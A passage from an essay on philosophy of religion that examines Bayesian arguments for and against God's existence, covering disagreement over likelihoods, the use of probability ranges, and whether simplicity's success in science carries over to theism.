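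If people disagree about the likelihoods, more evidence can widen their disagreement about God. Suppose two people both start out 50% sure that God exists, but one thinks that each new piece of independent evidence is twice as probable if God exists as if he doesn't, and the other thinks it is half as probable. After ten pieces, the first is 99.9% sure that God exists and the second is 99.9% sure that he doesn't. Unwin and Shermer started with the same prior but ended far apart because they disagreed about the likelihoods.

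The two sides in this debate find it hard to agree on likelihoods because they picture the alternatives differently. Mawson (2017), in *Doing natural theology consistently with theism and why one might stop trying*, notes that theists like Swinburne seem to need premises about what the world would have been like if theism were false. An atheist thinks this world is already such a world, while a theist who believes that nothing could exist without God will find it hard even to consider one.

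Clayton (1997), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, concludes that Bayesian calculations can't settle the dispute, because theists and naturalists bring different background assumptions to it. His example is common ancestry, the theory that all living things descend from the same early organisms. He thinks the two sides are right to give it different prior probabilities, because naturalists need something like it, while theists can also suppose that God created different kinds of life separately. The example suggests that he is too pessimistic. Many theists have come to accept common ancestry because of the evidence from fossils and genes. Whatever one believes about God, that evidence is much more probable if the theory is true than if it is false. Different priors don't prevent agreement when the likelihoods are clear, but the likelihoods aren't clear in the dispute about God himself.

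Clayton prefers to look for the best explanation, and he wants people to ask more precise questions, such as why the universe contains this much order rather than less, instead of why there are human beings. This is good practice because it specifies an alternative, as a forensic expert has to. But his method begins by discarding implausible explanations, and he accepts that theists and naturalists will judge plausibility differently. He then recommends the explanation that would give the most understanding if it were true, but people may find a false explanation deeply satisfying.

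### Ranges instead of single numbers

A person who can't defend an exact prior could use a range. The usual method is to apply Bayes' theorem to every value in the range. If the prior probability of theism is anywhere from 1% to 50%, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20, the posterior probability is between 17% and 95%. If the ratio could be anything from 2 to 20, the posterior is between 2% and 95%.

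Such a wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure like Unwin's 67%. The Forensic Science Regulator similarly advises giving only an order of magnitude when data are limited. A range can also show where further argument would help. In the first case, a good reason to raise the bottom of the prior range from 1% to 20% would narrow the posterior range to between 83% and 95%. A better estimate of the evidence could not narrow it as much while the prior remained so uncertain.

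But the ends of a range need defending as much as a single number does. Showing that the prior is at least 1% is no easier than showing that it is 10%. Someone who avoids the problem by choosing the whole range from 0% to 100% can never learn anything, as Climenhaga's example of the stars spelling out a creed illustrates. Ranges also make decisions harder. If the probability of rain is between 5% and 30%, the builder who should cover his concrete when it is above 10% doesn't know what to do. And a forecaster who always said "between 0% and 100%" would never be wrong, so nobody could score her forecasts in the usual way.

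Norton, who thinks probabilities can't express neutral evidence, would object even to the range, because every number in it is still a probability.

### Does a good record on checkable questions carry over?

Although nobody can check a probability for God's existence against outcomes, people can use other questions to test the methods that produce it. If preferring simple hypotheses has worked well for physicists and detectives, perhaps that preference deserves some trust in arguments about God too.

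But past success fits both the hypothesis that the method works everywhere and the hypothesis that it works only where people can check it. Both predict the same successes, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however long the record grows. Swinburne can answer with a puzzle about emeralds. Something is "grue" if it is green before 2050 or blue afterwards. Every emerald so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. He could say that "simplicity works, but only where we can check" is the same kind of artificial hypothesis.

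Simple theories have a good record in physics partly because experiments eliminate false ones. Suppose physicists propose 100 simple theories, of which 10 are true, and experiments eliminate 99% of the false ones. About 11 theories survive, and about 92% of those are true. Anyone who looked only at the survivors would think simplicity an excellent guide to truth, although an untested simple theory would have only a 10% chance of being true. The real proportions are unknown, but physics has succeeded by using simplicity and experiment together, whereas theism has simplicity without experimental tests.

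A good record on one question may not carry over to a closely related one. The Weather Channel's forecasts beat the base rate for the next day but not for nine days ahead, although the company was predicting the same thing in the same places. People know this only because they could check the nine-day forecasts too.

The most useful evidence would come from answers that nobody could check when they were first given but that could be checked later. Atoms are an encouraging case, since scientists argued for them long before anyone could detect one. Newton's belief that God had arranged the planets' orbits is discouraging, because later physics overturned it. A fair count would need a list of such cases chosen without knowing how they turned out. But Swinburne's main claims concern things he thinks science can never explain, such as why there are any laws of nature. If he is right, later discoveries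 in physics will neither overturn nor confirm his explanation.
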